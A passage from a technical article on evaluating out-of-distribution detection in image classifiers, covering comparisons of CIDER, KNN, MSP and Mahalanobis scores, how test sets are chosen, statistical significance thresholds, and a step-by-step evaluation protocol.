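| ConvNeXt-L | 80.8 | 86.2 | 89.0 |
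| DeiT3-B (transformer) | 83.0 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| EVA02-B (transformer) | 81.5 | 75.2 | 86.5 |

KNN did worse than MSP on both transformers, and the Mahalanobis distance beat MSP everywhere, by 4 to 8 points. Someone who fine-tuned EVA02-B with CIDER and used only KNN to compare it with the original would have a baseline 11 points below what the original network can achieve.

Pretraining can also help. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels. In every test they ran, this classifier detected OOD images better than a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet with labels. DINOv2 may have seen many of the "unknown" classes during pretraining, so the result shows a practical advantage but is not evidence about losses.

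### Choosing the unknown images

Changing the test images can affect results as much as the differences that papers report between losses. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) examined 11 popular OOD sets for ImageNet and found that cleaning them lowered average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2% with the same detectors. The reduction ranged from 0.7 points on one set to 25.1 on another. The paper also introduces a much harder test set, built from ImageNet's own validation images. No combination of 21 scores and eight networks got below an FPR95 of 64.4% on it, and one network that averaged 21.2% on the other sets had an FPR95 of 65.0%.

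An average over several test sets can also hide a loss on one of them. Extended LogitNorm improved average near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet by 0.9 points, but it gained 3.3 points on NINCO and lost 1.6 on SSB-hard, the set built from the harder unknown classes of Vaze and colleagues.

Results on the unknown classes used in training or tuning are poor predictors of results on other unknown classes. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) trained ResNet-50s on three selections of ImageNet classes. In the first, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown classes were very different. Some of the networks also trained on "negative" images from additional classes, with equal target probabilities for all the known classes. This improved almost every score tested. But most methods that were good at rejecting new images from the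 negative classes did poorly on entirely new classes, especially those similar to the known ones.

A detector should also accept unusual photographs of known classes. Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, stylised and newly collected pictures of ImageNet classes to the known test images. Near-OOD AUROC then fell by more than 10 points for most methods. A loss that makes classes tighter could worsen this problem by leaving a blurred photograph of a dog outside the dog cluster. A test with only clean photographs would not reveal this.

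### How large a gain has to be

Suppose an engineer trains each method $n$ times and the AUROCs have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. A difference between the two averages is hard to put down to chance when it exceeds roughly

$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

where $t$ is 2.8 for three runs of each and 2.3 for five. Applied to Zhang and colleagues' three runs, the formula gives:

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | Needed |
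|---|---|---|
| CIDER and KNN, CIFAR-10 near | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| CIDER and MSP, CIFAR-100 far | +2.7 | 1.3 |
| CIDER and MSP, CIFAR-100 near | −7.2 | 0.6 |
| CIDER and KNN, 200 ImageNet classes, near | −1.0 | 2.8 |

If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which is typical of the CIFAR tests, a gain must exceed 0.9 points with three runs or 0.6 with five to be statistically significant. FPR95 is noisier, and CIDER's average on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs in the original experiments. If the baseline varies as much, the gain in FPR95 must exceed about 4.5 points with three runs or 2.9 with five.

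Comparisons on some datasets need far more runs. On Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates whether a bird lives on land or water, Regmi found that CIDER led MSP by 7.4 points on unknown images with a familiar background, but CIDER's standard deviation between runs was 7.9 points.

These limits cover only variation from the random starting point. Results also vary with the choice of unknown classes. For cross-entropy, Vaze and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUROC across five splits, depending on the dataset. The engineer should therefore test both methods on the same splits and compare them within each split.

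### A step-by-step protocol

1. **Set the target first.** Decide which error matters, for example the share of unknown images accepted when the detector keeps 95% of known ones, and how large an improvement would justify a second training recipe.
2. **Prepare the unknown images.** Hold back some similar classes for validation and different ones for the final test. Add images from an unrelated source to both, and include unusual photographs of known classes on the known side. Look through the unknown images for known classes.
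3. **Tune cross-entropy properly.** Try longer training, a better learning-rate schedule and stronger augmentation. Test label smoothing and mixed images separately, and judge them by detection on the validation classes as well as by accuracy.
4. **Compare a few scores.** MSP, the maximum logit, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features cover the main types. Choose one on the validation images. If it meets the target, there is no need for a specialised loss.
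5. **Train the specialised loss on equal terms.** Start from the same weights, and match the number of images processed, counting SupCon's and CIDER's two copies of each image separately. Try as many settings as for the baseline, and let each method stop at its best validation epoch.
6. **Run both at least three times, and preferably five.** Compare them once under the same score and once with the best validation score for each. Use the formula to check the difference.
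7. **Break the result down.** Report every OOD set separately, along with accuracy and the AUROC for correctly classified known images. A gain on house numbers cannot make up for a loss on foxes if foxes are what the system will meet.
8. **Count the running costs.** CIDER and KNN need stored training features, and Zhang and colleagues found that such scores can take orders of magnitude longer than MSP. Storing a small random sample of the features reduces this cost, so the final test should use the version that will actually run.
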